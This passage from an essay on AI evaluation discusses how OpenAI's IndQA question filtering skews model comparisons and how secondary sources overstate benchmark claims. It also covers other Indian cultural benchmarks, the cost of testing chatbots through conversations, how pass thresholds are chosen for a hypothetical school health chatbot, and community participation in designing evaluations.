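OpenAI claims only that its models have improved significantly on Indian languages over time and still have a lot of room to improve. It cautions against comparing a model's Tamil score with its Hindi score, because the questions differ between languages. It also says that its method of selecting questions could put its own models at a disadvantage against those of other companies, because it kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed to answer acceptably.

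OpenAI doesn't apply the second caveat to its claim about improvement. It filtered the questions against GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, but only partly against GPT-5. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of a large set of questions correctly, independently of each other. If the test's makers keep only the questions the first model failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 50%. Real models overlap much more than this in what they get right, and OpenAI kept a question only if a majority of its models failed it. Still, the filter probably makes the improvement from the older models to GPT-5 look larger than it was. Comparisons between later models, none of which were used in the filtering, should be more reliable.

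GPT-5 scored 34.9% at launch, according to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site. As with CulturALL, the filter removed most of the easy questions. A correctly scoped claim would be "GPT-5 earned 34.9% of the available points on difficult questions about Indian culture that most of OpenAI's strongest earlier models had failed."

Other people's descriptions of a benchmark can claim much more than the developer's. In *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*, an article for IBM, Sivaram writes that OpenAI claims IndQA gives a clearer picture of "real-world readiness". OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain that phrase. Sivaram also wrongly lists health among the benchmark's ten subjects, and mentions healthcare as a sector where this kind of progress is critical. A hospital that relied on the article could easily conclude that IndQA had tested models on healthcare.

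*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tests six models on 3,471 factual questions about India in each of 20 languages and scores the replies by several methods. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Mini change order depending on the scoring method, so a claim that one of them knows more about India has to specify the method. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), five open-weight models did well on several safety tasks but worse on Indian cultural knowledge, so a good safety result can't replace a cultural one.

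A buyer may also struggle to compare Indian models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that their developers report results on different tests, none of which has become a common standard. The names of tests can also mislead, since SANSKRITI is an academic test of cultural knowledge, while the separate "Sanskriti" evaluation of BharatGen's Param2 model concerns multilingual language ability.

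Voice of India, an independent evaluation platform launched in August 2026, might help. Its planned coverage includes cultural appropriateness, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). Users will still need to know what behaviour earns a good score on cultural appropriateness.

### Costs, thresholds and who decides

Conversations cost more to test, and evaluators may object that they cost too much. Bean and colleagues point out that even single written answers are harder and more expensive to score than multiple-choice ones. In the school plan, three raters would each read 400 conversations for the adaptation test, and a nurse would read the 600 about illness. At two minutes per conversation, that is 60 hours, not counting time to train raters or resolve disagreements.

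Sixty hours is a lot for a volunteer group but very little for a national school service. Evaluators can also run 20 conversations first and stop if the chatbot ignores the cue in most of them. Many products, including the holiday tool, don't need the test. A developer who needs it but can't run it can still publish results for facts and framing and say that nobody has tested adaptation.

Thresholds are harder to defend, because they depend on value judgements. The freight company could calculate one only because both kinds of mistake cost it money. Nobody can do that when the harm is a pupil feeling that a chatbot has insulted their grandmother. There also seems to be no accepted minimum for any of the three levels, so the 85% in the school plan is only a number that a group of people might agree on.

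This is a good reason to publish the threshold, who chose it and why, along with the score. A parent who thinks a school should accept no less than 95% can then see that the chatbot falls short even in Shona. Even without a published threshold, deciding whether to launch requires a value judgement. The ministry could launch the chatbot in Shona alone, which would leave Ndebele speakers with a worse service, or make everyone wait, and neither the threshold nor the test results can settle which is fairer.

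Zahra and colleagues argue that the communities a system affects should help define the evaluation criteria. They also consider a score invalid when it guides deployment in a setting the benchmark was not designed for, even if the scoring is consistent. By that standard, a high score on IndQA would be no reason to use a model in Zimbabwean schools.

Community participation is practical, at least in India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) presents Samiksha, a method in which civil society organisations and community members help decide what to test, how to build the benchmark and how to score the answers. Its case study is about healthcare. For *UPDESH* (2025), researchers worked with a non-profit to collect 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages, on health, education, finance and law. The questions reflect what local people want to know, which may differ from what a researcher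 thinks is typical of their culture.

Community members shouldn't decide everything, though. Parents in the working group might prefer a chatbot that recommends herbal remedies for malaria, and the nurses would have to overrule them. The group might also represent teachers in Harare much better than families in a remote district. Evaluators should pay participants and report who took part and what they disagreed about. Participation matters most for languages with little training data. Nejadgholi and colleagues think tests in such languages will require community partnerships.

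Even a good evaluation may not lead to any improvement. If the chatbot gets 79% of the Ndebele questions right, publishing that score won't improve its answers. Nejadgholi and colleagues concede that rigorous measurement can't by itself resolve the harms of systems built mainly around English. They cite Wallach and colleagues' warning that a measurement framework shows what an evaluation captures and omits but doesn't automatically lead to better outcomes.

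Improvement is more likely if each threshold has a consequence for missing it. The ministry could decide in advance that if the chatbot fails on facts in Ndebele, a teacher will answer health questions in Ndebele until the developer fixes the problem and the chatbot passes a test with new questions. The ministry would also need to find out what happens to pupils after the launch, for example whether Ndebele speakers stop using the chatbot sooner than Shona speakers, or whether school nurses start hearing about bad advice.
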